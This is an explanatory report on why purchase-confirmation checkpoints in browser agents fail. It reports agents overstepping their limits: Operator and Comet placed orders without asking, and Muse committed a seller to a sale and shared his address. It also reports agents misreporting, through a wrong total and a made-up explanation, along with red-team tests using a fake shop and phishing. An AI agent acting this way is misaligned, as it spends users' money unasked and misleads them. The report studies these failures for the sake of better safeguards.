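# Why purchase confirmation checkpoints fail in browser and computer-use agents

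## What is a purchase confirmation checkpoint?

A purchase confirmation checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent must stop and get the user's approval before it spends the user's money. This report covers checkpoints in computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through code that does the same. Many of them are browser agents, which work inside a web browser, often one where the user has already signed in to shops and email. When a user asks the agent to reorder groceries or book a train, it finds the site, fills the cart and goes through the checkout. The checkpoint belongs just before the click that completes the purchase.

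Agents need checkpoints because they make mistakes. Before OpenAI released its browser agent Operator in January 2025, it ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, including purchases. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly serious. One of those five was a wrong item in a food delivery order. If the agent had asked for confirmation before ordering, the user could have noticed the wrong item and removed it.

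### The agent's loop and an ordinary checkout

An agent repeatedly observes the page, chooses an action and acts. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator, which takes in a screenshot, reasons about it in text, and then picks a click, a scroll or some typing for other software to carry out. In the version that Google offers to developers, the model returns a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the developer's program carries it out, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. Some checkpoints work by having the program decline to carry out a proposed click.

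Since 2025, the loop has come to allow more actions per turn. OpenAI's preview tool for developers returned one action per turn. OpenAI's *Computer use* explains that the replacement returns a list of actions for the developer's program to run in order. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends that the model write short scripts, so that a single call can combine many clicks. A script that enters an address, presses "Continue" and then presses "Place order" would complete the purchase before the model had seen the page showing the total. OpenAI advises checking the screen after each short group of actions, which helps if a group ends after the total appears and before the order is placed.

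Suppose a user asks for a $40 kettle. A typical checkout runs like this:

1. On the product page, the agent presses "Add to cart".
2. The cart page shows the kettle and perhaps a pre-ticked box for a $12 warranty. The agent presses "Checkout".
3. The shop asks for a sign-in, an address and a delivery method.
4. The payment page asks for a card number or offers a saved card.
5. The review page lists the items, the delivery charge and the total, above a button marked "Place order".
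6. A final page thanks the customer and gives an order number.

The commit step is the action after which the user owes money or has agreed to a future charge. Here it is the click on "Place order". Until then, the user can close the tab and owe nothing. Shops often call the last page the "order confirmation", which is misleading because it appears after the user has placed the order.

Developers write a confirmation policy to tell an agent which actions need the user's approval. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of Operator's policy, a copy of which was obtained by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The policy instructed the model to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including "submitting purchases", but not before adding items to a cart. Under Google's sample policy for developers, the agent likewise fills in everything and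 stops before the last irreversible click. The review page is a sensible place to ask because it is the only page that shows both the full order and the total price.

The purchase click commits the user to whatever was selected on the earlier pages. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), which studies web agents on deceptive pages, counts purchases, subscriptions and add-ons as commitments. By its definition, an agent can make a commitment by leaving a preselected option unchanged, or by pressing "Continue" or "Checkout". For example, if a warranty is preselected, an agent that checks out without deselecting it buys the warranty too.

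### Kinds of checkpoint

In the simplest kind of checkpoint, the model itself stops and asks the user to confirm the purchase. OpenAI trained Operator to do this, and when it moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, it added training data meant to teach the model when to confirm and when to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). This kind of checkpoint can fail when the model doesn't recognize a click as a purchase and so doesn't ask.

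Surrounding software can force the stop instead. Google runs a separate safety system over each proposed action, and that system can return the verdict "require_confirmation"; one of its categories covers payments and retail checkout. The developer's program must then put the question to the user. A research system called *Magentic-UI* (2025) sorts actions in advance into always, maybe and never irreversible. Scrolling never needs approval and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button falls under "maybe", so a second model judges each click. Since most purchases happen by clicking a button, the stop still depends on a model's judgment, only a different model's. (Such a second model is a reviewing classifier, and a later section weighs how well they work.)

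In a takeover, the agent hands the browser to the user for a step the agent should not perform. At launch, OpenAI's Operator asked users to take over for logins and payment details, and it took no screenshots while they typed (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). A takeover at the payment page protects the card number but comes one page before the commit step, so the agent can still place the order after the user hands the browser back. A takeover for the "Place order" click is much stronger because the user places the order.

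Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan at the start. This lets the user correct a misunderstanding early, but the agent may not have seen a price by then. For roughly this reason, OpenAI advises developers against asking early. It recommends that the agent do all the safe work it can and pause when the next action creates a risk.

In watch mode, which OpenAI used in Operator and then in its successor, ChatGPT agent, the agent paused in sensitive contexts if the user became inactive or navigated away. Watch mode did not require the user to approve any particular action, so it could only ensure that someone was there to object. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives email and banking accounts as examples of sensitive contexts, so an ordinary shop might not have triggered watch mode.

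### Four ways a checkpoint fails

The most obvious failure is a missed confirmation, where the agent completes an action that needs approval without prompting the user. Operator did this in early 2025 when it bought eggs for a journalist. The agent is at fault if the policy covered the action, and the developer is at fault if the policy omitted it or the software ignored a verdict to stop.

A confirmation prompt can also come too late. On some sites, the "Continue" button places the order. An agent that mistakes it for an ordinary step will click it, reach the thank-you page and only then ask the user whether to go ahead. The agent has misidentified the commit step, though a seller who labels the button badly is partly responsible.

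A confirmation prompt can also appear in time but misstate the purchase. Suppose the agent asks whether to order the kettle for $40, the user agrees, and the shop charges $52 because the order includes a warranty. The user did not approve the purchase the agent made, and the error is the agent's or the prompt designer's. In July 2026 OpenAI advised users to check the website, the item, the price and the proposed action before confirming. That is good advice, but a user who reads only the agent's summary in a chat window has nothing to check it against.

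Finally, the user may approve without checking, which is called rubber-stamping. This is formally the user's error, but how much blame is fair depends on how many prompts came before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Neither study concerns shopping, and a price is easier to read than a line of code, so the proportions may not carry over to purchases.

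### Recall and needless prompts

Confirmation recall is the share of actions needing approval for which the agent did ask. A needless prompt is a request for approval of an action that didn't need it. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a week, and 20 of them are commit steps. Three confirmation policies might give these results:

| The agent asks at | Prompts | Commit steps caught | Recall | Needless prompts |
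|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons marked "Buy" or "Place order" | 15 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 1 |
| Any button on a page that looks like the end of a checkout | 25 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 7 |
| Every "Continue", "Save" and "Submit" as well | 60 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 40 |

The agent can't see whether a click will cost money, so it relies on signs such as a label, a price or a card form, and asks the user to confirm when the evidence seems strong enough. If it asks on weaker evidence, it catches the occasional purchase behind a "Continue" button but also interrupts many harmless clicks that look the same. In the last row, two prompts in three are needless, and the user learns that the answer is nearly always yes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many prompts cause approval fatigue, where people review requests less carefully as they mount up,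 while too few allow irreversible damage. It proposes using fixed rules to block dangerous actions and approve low-risk ones, leaving only the rest to a person.

The trade-off usually holds, but better evidence can improve both numbers at once. *SEAM* (2026) estimated its size by rebuilding an agent's exact state at the review page, then either letting the agent continue or first asking it, not the user, whether to submit or stop. Asking reduced the share of harmful tasks that agents confirmed by 5 to 12 percentage points, and the share of harmless tasks they completed by less than 3 points. Nearly all the benefit came from cases where the warning sign was on the review page itself, where harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. Asking made almost no difference when the agent had read the crucial fact in an email several steps earlier.

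Recall also measures only whether the agent asked. A prompt that shows the wrong price counts as a success, and so does one the user approves without reading. OpenAI credited confirmations with cutting the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, and reported an average confirmation recall of 92%. If the two figures describe similar tasks, users would have to catch nearly every mistake the agent showed them, which seems optimistic.

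### From Operator to late 2026

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT agent on July 17. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the independent AI Agent Index, lists cart checkout among the tasks that needed the user's input. According to the same entry, the agent could sometimes proceed when the user gave no feedback. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, with 1,000 subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the agent asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. On January 28, 2026, Google launched auto browse, which lets its Gemini model operate the Chrome browser. 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy button themselves.

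OpenAI has since closed ChatGPT agent. Its replacement for web tasks runs in a browser on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent asks for confirmation in the chat before making a payment, even if the user has already given it permission to visit the site. The agent can keep working after the user closes their computer, and it pauses when it needs an answer. OpenAI now calls the user back to make the decision instead of making sure that somebody is watching.

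Google's current help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, is more cautious than the launch coverage. Auto browse shows the user a plan before it starts and "may" ask the user to take over to finalize a transaction. But the page also warns that auto browse might complete a purchase "without your permission", and it holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

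Two Anthropic pages contradict each other on whether Claude can make purchases. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take in any mode, including the one that skips all approvals. According to *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude "still asks" before making a purchase, which implies that it will buy if the user agrees. A user who has read only one of these pages could be wrong about whether Claude will refuse a purchase or ask for approval.

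## What happened in the best-documented cases?

Few published accounts of unwanted purchases by agents are detailed enough to examine. Three stand out: a grocery order that OpenAI's Operator placed for a newspaper columnist, a test purchase that a security company staged with Perplexity's Comet browser, and a delivery of 72 eggs to a man whose shopping list didn't include eggs. Operator and Comet skipped the confirmation. The man who received the eggs seems to have placed the order himself without noticing them.

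### Operator and the $31 eggs

Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described his case in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had been testing Operator, which OpenAI was then offering as a preview to subscribers on its $200 plan, for a week. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered."

Operator needed Fowler's logins to search grocery delivery services, so he supplied them. He didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts, which Operator could now use to make purchases. It found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. It then clicked around for a while without messaging him, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted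 him to a purchase on Instacart.

Fowler pieced together the bill afterwards:

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| **Total** | **$31.43** |

The eggs cost more than twice Mercato's price but made up less than half of the total. Instacart may still have been the cheaper way to get a single dozen, because reaching Mercato's minimum with eggs alone would have taken four cartons, or $23.96 before any delivery charge. Operator placed an order without showing Fowler this comparison, which was what he wanted.

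The agent was at fault for this missed confirmation because OpenAI's policy required Operator to ask before any purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. "We're actively examining why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations," the company said. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI had seen other missed confirmations. Watch mode didn't stop Operator either, and it carried on at Instacart after Fowler left.

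### The wrong total

Operator reported the purchase in its own window after making it, but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees. That can't be the whole explanation, because no combination of the charges on the bill adds up to $19.68. The page may have shown a different total earlier, or Operator may have misread a figure or added wrongly.

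The wrong total suggests that a confirmation prompt might also have misstated the price. If Operator had stopped before the last click and described the order from the same screen, it might well have asked Fowler to approve $19.68. He would presumably have refused at any price, since he had only asked it to find eggs. But a user who did want the eggs could have approved $19.68 and then paid about 60% more.

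Fowler caught Operator in a similar error the same week. He was paying Comcast $68 a month for internet service and asked Operator to find a cheaper plan in his account. Operator reported a plan for $13 a month. That seemed too low, so Fowler looked at the browser window and saw that Comcast had written "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. He then asked Operator for the full price with taxes and fees. This time it gave the right total and found in the fine print that the price would go up by $16 after an introductory period. By those figures, he would eventually have paid about $3 a month more than before.

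Operator read the price correctly when Fowler asked for all of it, but got it wrong when he let the agent decide how much detail to give. One exchange is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to make agents list every charge in a confirmation prompt and to let the user see the page itself. Fowler noticed the missing minus sign only because he could look at Comcast's page.

### Why didn't Operator ask?

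Neither Fowler nor OpenAI published a full transcript, so any account of the cause is inference. Operator may have taken a request for eggs "I can have delivered" as a request to have them delivered (a later section covers how agents infer permission from instructions). It may have treated Fowler's permission to add eggs to a cart on Mercato as permission to order them on Instacart. The saved card may have shortened the checkout so much that Operator didn't recognize the last click as a purchase. Or it may have recognized the purchase and failed to follow its policy.

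The details Fowler recovered give a little evidence of what Operator understood during the checkout. It declined an Instacart membership on the way, so it was reading at least some of what the pages showed. The tip also suggests that it was following the checkout, since an agent doesn't need to tip to find out a price. But Instacart may have preselected the tip, in which case it shows only that Operator left it alone. Operator reported the purchase afterwards, which shows that it had registered the purchase by then, but not what it had expected the click to do.

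OpenAI hasn't released the log, which makes my reading harder to defend. The company's promise to detect "ambiguous scenarios" is the closest it has come to a diagnosis, and it fits the idea that the model misjudged what Fowler had asked for. But OpenAI announced that remedy alongside generally stricter confirmation rules and didn't tie either to a cause.

OpenAI had trained Operator's model to request confirmation before a purchase, and in Fowler's case it failed to do so. Fowler wrote that the AI "went rogue" and broke out of its guardrails, but nothing in his account suggests that a separate barrier stood between Operator and the order button, or that Operator found a way around one. More training might make the model request confirmation more reliably, but a barrier outside the model would have blocked the order even when the model failed to make the request.

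The case has been widely repeated, but every version relies on Fowler's account. The NZ Herald reprinted his column with the same figures, and AARP, the American organization for older people, later retold it. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, dates the purchase to February 7, 2025 and relies only on his report. Fowler is still a good witness because he wrote under his own name, gave an itemized bill, and asked OpenAI about the purchase, and the company admitted the error. None of the other cases has a comparable admission from the developer.

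### A fake Walmart shop

In August 2025, the security company Guardio published *Scamlexity*, a report on its test of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. The researchers Nati Tal and Shaked Chen made a fake Walmart shop, with product listings and a working checkout, by giving a single prompt to Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, was active in Comet but didn't block the page.

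With the fake shop open, the researchers told Comet, "Buy me an Apple Watch." Comet read the page's code to find the right buttons and added a watch to the cart. It then filled in the browser's saved address and credit card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. According to Guardio, the site contained plenty of clues that it didn't belong to Walmart. The researchers had built the shop themselves, so nobody lost money.

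The result varied when Guardio repeated the test. In some runs Comet treated the shop as suspicious and refused, in others it paused and asked the person to complete the checkout, and in others it completed the purchase itself. Guardio does not report how many runs it did or how many ended each way, so the test shows that Comet could buy from a fake shop on its own, but not how often it did.

The Australian technology publication iTnews got a different result when it tried some online purchases with Comet. The browser would fill a cart but would not check out with personal and payment details. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* also reports that Comet has limits that should keep it from entering such details or finalizing a transaction. If those limits were in force during Guardio's test, the runs that ended in a purchase were failures by Perplexity's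 own standard.

The two findings are compatible. If Comet completed the purchase in one run out of four, someone who tried it three times would see no purchase about 42% of the time. The sites and the version of Comet may also have differed. Refusals in a few trials are weak evidence that an agent always refuses, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a checkpoint after testing it by hand.

Guardio has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products to consumers, and it uses the report to promote its own scam detection. It chose which run to describe at length, but it also reported the runs in which Comet behaved well, which made its story less dramatic. It is sensible to accept that the purchase happened and to treat the report's larger claims about AI browsers as advocacy.

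### Would asking have helped?

Comet's purchase was a missed confirmation, but it differs from Fowler's in that the user had asked the agent to buy something. What the user never got was a chance to check the seller, the model and the price. (Whether "Buy me an Apple Watch" should count as permission for a particular order is a question for a later section.)

A confirmation prompt might not have prevented this purchase. An agent that mistook the shop for Walmart would have asked whether to buy the watch from Walmart, and the user would have had little reason to say no. To help, the prompt would have needed to show the site's actual address, preferably supplied by the browser, since the agent's own description would repeat its mistake.

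Handing the checkout over to a person is better than nothing, but it has a similar weakness. The person may trust a fake shop because the agent has been working there without flagging a problem. In a Guardio test, researchers sent a fake Wells Fargo email from an address that plainly didn't belong to a bank. Comet marked the email as a task, opened its link to a real phishing page and prompted the user to enter a login. The user had to decide whether to do so without having seen the suspicious address.

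Even a working checkpoint just before "Place order" would come too late to protect a card number from a criminal's page, which can copy the number as soon as it appears in the form. On an unfamiliar site, the agent therefore has to ask before it fills in the payment details.

### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026 Matt Smith of Rebellionaire, an investment firm, posted on X that "an LLM hallucination resulted in 72 eggs being delivered to my house". *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his conversation with the agent, which he included as a screenshot. Smith had given the agent a photo of his shopping list. The agent told him it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out".

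Smith demanded an explanation. The agent said it could find no note of why it had chosen four cartons of eggs, then suggested it had misread the line for eggs in the photo of his list. Smith pointed out that his list didn't include eggs. "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me," the agent answered.

The headline on Landymore's article is that the agent ordered the eggs, but according to the agent's message, it only filled the cart and Smith placed the order. If the message is accurate, the checkpoint failed because Smith rubber-stamped the purchase without checking the cart. The agent made the original mistake, but under a policy like Operator's it could add items to a cart without asking, so it was up to Smith to notice the eggs before ordering.

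Smith's screenshot doesn't establish what he saw before he approved the order, so it is unclear how careless he was. Four cartons of eggs are easier to miss in an order of forty items than in an order of five. If the agent also gave him a summary that left out the eggs, more of the fault lies with the agent, because the purchase he approved was misstated. Either way, the agent could have caught the problem by comparing the cart with his list and telling him which items were not on it. He would then have had one line to check instead of the whole order.

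The statement that Smith checked out is the weak point in this account, because it comes from the agent, which gave a false explanation in the same conversation. A language model asked about an earlier action writes a plausible answer from whatever record it still has. If the agent had a record of the cart, it may be right about the cart and who paid. It had much less to go on when explaining why it picked four cartons, and it guessed. Smith's complaint, as Landymore reports it, is that the eggs were added, and Landymore quotes no objection from him to the words "you checked out". The agent's version is therefore more likely than not to be true, but a copy of the order history would be far better evidence.

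### A sale that the seller didn't expect

In another first-hand account from 2026, an agent committed its user to a sale without going through a checkout. Matt Robb of Toronto was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September, a few days after Meta launched its agent, Muse. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, based on screenshots that Robb posted, that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed to a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't realize that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating, and at that point it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

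In October, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* gave a fuller account. Robb said that a standing message setting had let Muse arrange the pickup, and that he had expected another approval before any visit. Muse's reply had suggested that he was home, but he was away when the buyer arrived. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange, so this case has some outside support, unlike Smith's.

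Muse promised a sale and gave out a home address without asking first, though most people would expect it to ask. Whether it skipped a required confirmation depends on what the message setting covered. If the setting allowed Muse to settle a sale by itself, the agent followed its policy, and the policy Meta wrote was bad. Robb had agreed to let Muse answer messages, but he seems not to have understood that it could commit him to a sale by doing so.

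Meta's rule for purchases is tighter. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that when Meta brought Muse to the UK in November, it said each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a way to pay. A rule like that works where there is a checkout. On a site where people agree on prices by message, an agent can commit its user by writing "Yes, $50 is fine, come at six", and software that monitors for payment pages would not detect this.

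### How much can these cases show?

The best-documented cases show that purchase confirmation checkpoints do fail. OpenAI admitted that Operator skipped a confirmation in ordinary use, and Comet skipped one in a test. If Smith's agent is right about who checked out, a person who had the final click also let an unwanted order through. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that an agent always asks before it buys.

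These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many purchases went smoothly. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page lists Fowler's purchase with a single report, but the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of failures. If an agent with a confirmation recall of 92%, the average that OpenAI reported for Operator, made 1,000 purchases, it would skip the prompt 80 times. In most of those 80 cases, the user would have wanted the item anyway and wouldn't complain. If one purchase in 20 had something wrong, about four of the 80 would annoy the customer, and perhaps none of those four customers would write about it. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a fairly common failure could go almost entirely unreported.

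The people who do write about these failures are unusual. Fowler reviews technology for a living, Smith posted for an audience on X, and Guardio was looking for a failure. The Information, a technology news site, published a first-person article titled *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. Near misses like that must be common among people who don't publish their experiences. Funny stories also spread more widely than dull ones, which may be why two of the three purchases here involve eggs.

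The sample is skewed towards errors that are easy to notice. Fowler got a phone alert within minutes, Smith found six dozen eggs at his door, and Robb's buyer turned up at his building. A $12 warranty that an agent leaves in the cart, or a free trial that starts charging a month later, is easier to miss. The customer may find the charge on a card statement long afterwards and not connect it with the agent, so published stories probably underreport small and recurring charges more than unwanted groceries.

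## How does an agent recognize that a click will spend money?

The agent has to infer that a click will spend money, because web pages have no standard mark for buttons that do. In the browser, "Place order" is the same kind of object as "Search" or "Next". Before each click, the agent uses its training and its confirmation policy to interpret the page information it has received, then either clicks or asks the user.

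### What the agent receives

Suppose the agent has reached the review page for the $40 kettle. It probably receives a screenshot, which shows the page as a person would see it, but only the part that fits in the window.

Some agents also receive the page's code or its accessibility tree, a list of text and controls that browsers produce for screen-reading software. The tree gives the exact label of each button and may include a total further down the page. But Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fara-7B* that these trees are often noisy or incomplete, and that models relying on them may choose a hidden control or one that doesn't exist. Fara-7B, a small browser agent from Microsoft, works from screenshots alone.

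A page address that ends in "/checkout/review" also suggests that a purchase is close. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that receives only the first hundred characters of the address, without the parameters after any question mark, so it would receive "/checkout/review" but not "?step=final".

The agent also has a record of what it has done. Fara-1.5 keeps all its earlier written thoughts and actions but only the three latest screenshots. If a delivery charge appeared five pages ago, the model knows about it only if it wrote the figure down. (It has a special action for memorizing a fact such as a price.)

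Agents can easily neglect a limit that appears only on the screen. *SEAM* tested this with booking tasks in which the screen showed a budget or a similar limit, such as no tour above £250. The model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the limit in every run with reasoning switched off and in 93% of runs with it on. When the user stated the limit in the instruction, the model still broke it in 61% of runs with reasoning off and 39% with it on. The experiment didn't include the leading proprietary models, which were much more careful in *SEAM*'s safety tasks and might do better with budgets too.

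### What the confirmation policy asks for

Operator's policy was to ask for confirmation before the final step of a purchase but not before adding items to a cart. A user-published copy of the system prompt, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, dated January 24, 2025, also exempts "other intermediate steps" from confirmation.

The agent therefore has to know which step is final, and the policy gives no test for that. In the kettle checkout, "Checkout", "Continue" and "Place order" all move the purchase forward. Whether a step is final depends on what happens next, so the agent has to predict whether the click will lead to another form or to a thank-you page. If it isn't sure, it can't ask just to be safe, because it is also instructed not to ask at intermediate steps.

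According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI now trains the model to follow both a platform-level policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each product's developer can change. A developer could ask for more confirmations in a shopping app and fewer in a tool for testing websites. The model receives these policies as text in its instructions, so OpenAI can change the platform rules quickly if it discovers a problem. The card doesn't list the actions that the platform policy covers, so it is unclear whether a developer could turn off confirmation for purchases.

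OpenAI does advise developers on how to write their layer, and sorts actions into three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser security warning |
| The agent asks just before acting | Confirming a financial transaction; installing downloaded software |
| Permission in the original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading a file |

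Typing a card number into a form counts as sending it to the shop, so the agent needs permission for that as well. The user can give this permission in the original request if the request is specific enough.

Google's safety system sorts actions into seven categories, including financial transactions, account creation and legal agreements, and developers can switch off some of its checks. The system may still require confirmation after a developer has done so, and Google tells developers to handle these requests whatever settings they choose.

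Under Google's sample policy for developers, an agent buying the kettle might have to ask the user for confirmation five times: for the cookie banner, the login, the card number, the terms of service and the purchase itself. The user would have approved four prompts before reaching the only one that shows the finished order.

### What training adds

A model can't follow a written policy on "submitting purchases" unless it can recognize from the screen that a click would submit one. Developers teach models to do this with examples, and the two Fara papers describe the process in unusual detail.

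Microsoft's researchers say an agent should stop at a critical point, which they define as a binding transaction or agreement that needs the user's permission because it uses personal information, speaks for the user or is hard to reverse. To produce training examples for Fara-7B, they had other AI models carry out tasks on real websites. At every step, a supervising model used the last two screenshots to judge whether the next action would cross a critical point. If so, the software disabled every action except stopping. The model doing the task then wrote out why it had to stop, so Fara-7B could learn the reason along with the behavior.

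Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B on 23 tasks in replicas of popular websites, and it stopped in time in 19. In two of the four failures, it marked an email as read, which hardly matters. In another, it liked a post, as the user had asked, and in the last, it published a post without confirmation. None of the failures was a purchase, but the researchers acknowledge that 23 tasks is a small test.

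Fara-7B's training examples all stopped at critical points. Microsoft trained Fara-1.5 to ask for approval and then finish the task, which required examples of completed transactions. Its researchers didn't allow real checkouts during training, so they built six imitation services, including marketplaces, where an agent could complete a transaction without spending real money. They could compare a service's database before and after each run to see exactly what the agent had changed. They also had a model check each run, and rejected those that crossed a critical point without approval.

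This is a sensible way to train an agent, but Fara-1.5 learned how purchases end mostly from simulated ones. On an unfamiliar shop's site, it has to predict whether "Continue" will work as it did in training.

### How well can models judge a click?

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, ran the most direct test. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for actions with consequences, and labeled 4,939 actions on 193 sites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a cart was low-risk. Scheduling a test drive or sending an email was high-risk. The researchers then gave models the page, the proposed action and the definitions, and asked for the label. (*From Interaction to Impact* had posed a similar problem for phone apps in 2024, with 1,439 recorded actions and five models.)

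On 15 little-visited sites, OpenAI's o3 recognized only 26% to 31% of the high-risk actions, depending on whether it received a screenshot or the page's text. GPT-4o recognized 24% to 44%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini recognized 64% on those sites and 78% in one test on more familiar sites. But in the test on familiar sites, it labeled only 6.5% of low-risk actions correctly, probably because it treated many minor actions as serious. A checkpoint built on GPT-4o-mini would have caught more purchases because it would have asked the user to confirm nearly every action.

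The models also overestimated the risk of some actions. They rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk because of its label, though clicking it didn't necessarily submit an order. They gave the same rating to intermediate steps in a US passport application, where nothing happens until the applicant presses "Submit". Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor understanding of what a click does to a website.

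Training a small open model on about 2,000 labeled actions raised the share of high-risk actions it recognized from 14–22%, depending on the test, to 67–90%. The lowest score after training came from social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Before training, models generally did better with the page's text than with screenshots, but afterwards screenshots gave the best results. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low for financial transactions, because one risky action in 20 would still go unrecognized.

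These results overstate the problem for purchases today. The "high-risk" category included many actions besides spending money, and a purchase is usually easier to recognize because the page shows a price and a card form. The models are also old. OpenAI built its second version of Operator on o3, one of the models that did badly, and gave it extra training on when to confirm. That version asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in OpenAI's own test (a later section examines such scores). *WebGuard* is therefore stronger evidence that agents need to be taught to recognize these clicks than that current agents fail to recognize them.

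Recognition doesn't help if the agent goes ahead anyway. *SEAM* showed models the pages from a task, such as booking a hot tub for a pregnant client, and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. When they carried out the same tasks as agents, they completed 18% to 51% of the harmful actions. Some wrote out the danger in their reasoning and then confirmed the booking. The proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 3.6% of runs or fewer, though most of them also left many harmless bookings unfinished. An agent could fail in the same way with a purchase if it understands that a click will place an order but does not ask the user first.

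### Screens that agents misread

The mistakes below follow from how agents and checkouts work. The screens are illustrations except where a source is named, and nobody has published figures on how often each mistake leads to an unwanted purchase.

Vague labels are the simplest problem. Suppose two hotel sites each offer a double room for $180 above a button marked "Reserve". On one site the button opens a form, but on the other, where the user has a saved card, it books a non-refundable room. The two pages can look the same, so the agent would have to know the site or find the terms in the small print.

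A single-page checkout removes the clue that comes from moving between pages. A florist might put the bouquet, the address form, the card form and the total on one page, with a button marked "Submit" at the bottom. An agent that expects a review page to follow will press "Submit" to get there and buy the flowers. (Express checkouts, which a later section covers, go further and remove the forms.)

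Sometimes the total is off screen. On a ferry company's site, a "Confirm" button may stay fixed at the bottom of the window while the fare, port tax and luggage fee appear further down the page. The agent's screenshot then shows the button but no price, so the click looks like an ordinary step. Scrolling down would solve this, but some sites don't show the full cost anywhere. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that tests merchants' websites, describes an agent that has read everything a page shows for a hotel stay and still can't tell whether it fits the budget. In that case, the agent should tell the user that the final price is unknown.

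An agent can also find the price and misread it, as Operator did when it took "-$13" for a monthly fee. An agent that misreads a price usually still recognizes that it is buying something, so the likely result is a prompt with the wrong amount. But if the user has said to ask only about purchases over $100, an agent that reads "$89 per person" as the total will book a $356 tour for a family of four without asking. OpenAI recommends sending the model full-resolution screenshots to make its clicks more accurate, and this presumably helps with small print too.

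If pressing "Pay" opens a separate payment window, Google's sample program still takes a screenshot of the original page only, so the model would get an image showing no change. The agent might then press "Pay" again, as if the first click had failed. If the payment form opens on top of the page, it may cover the list of items just when the agent needs to check it. Google warns developers that unexpected pop-ups and layout changes can confuse the model.

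A pop-up can also appear while the model is thinking. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents choose an action from a screenshot taken before or at the start of their reasoning, so the action can be out of date by the time the software performs it. An agent might aim for "Close" and hit a "Pay now" button that has just appeared in the same place.

Pressing Enter can place an order without a click. In many web forms, pressing Enter in a text box has the same effect as pressing the form's main button. If a checkout page has a discount code box above a "Place order" button, an agent that types the code and presses Enter may buy the goods. Google's older computer-use model pressed Enter after typing unless told otherwise, while the newer models don't press it by default. A checkpoint that examines only clicks would miss the purchase under either default, because the action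 looks like typing.

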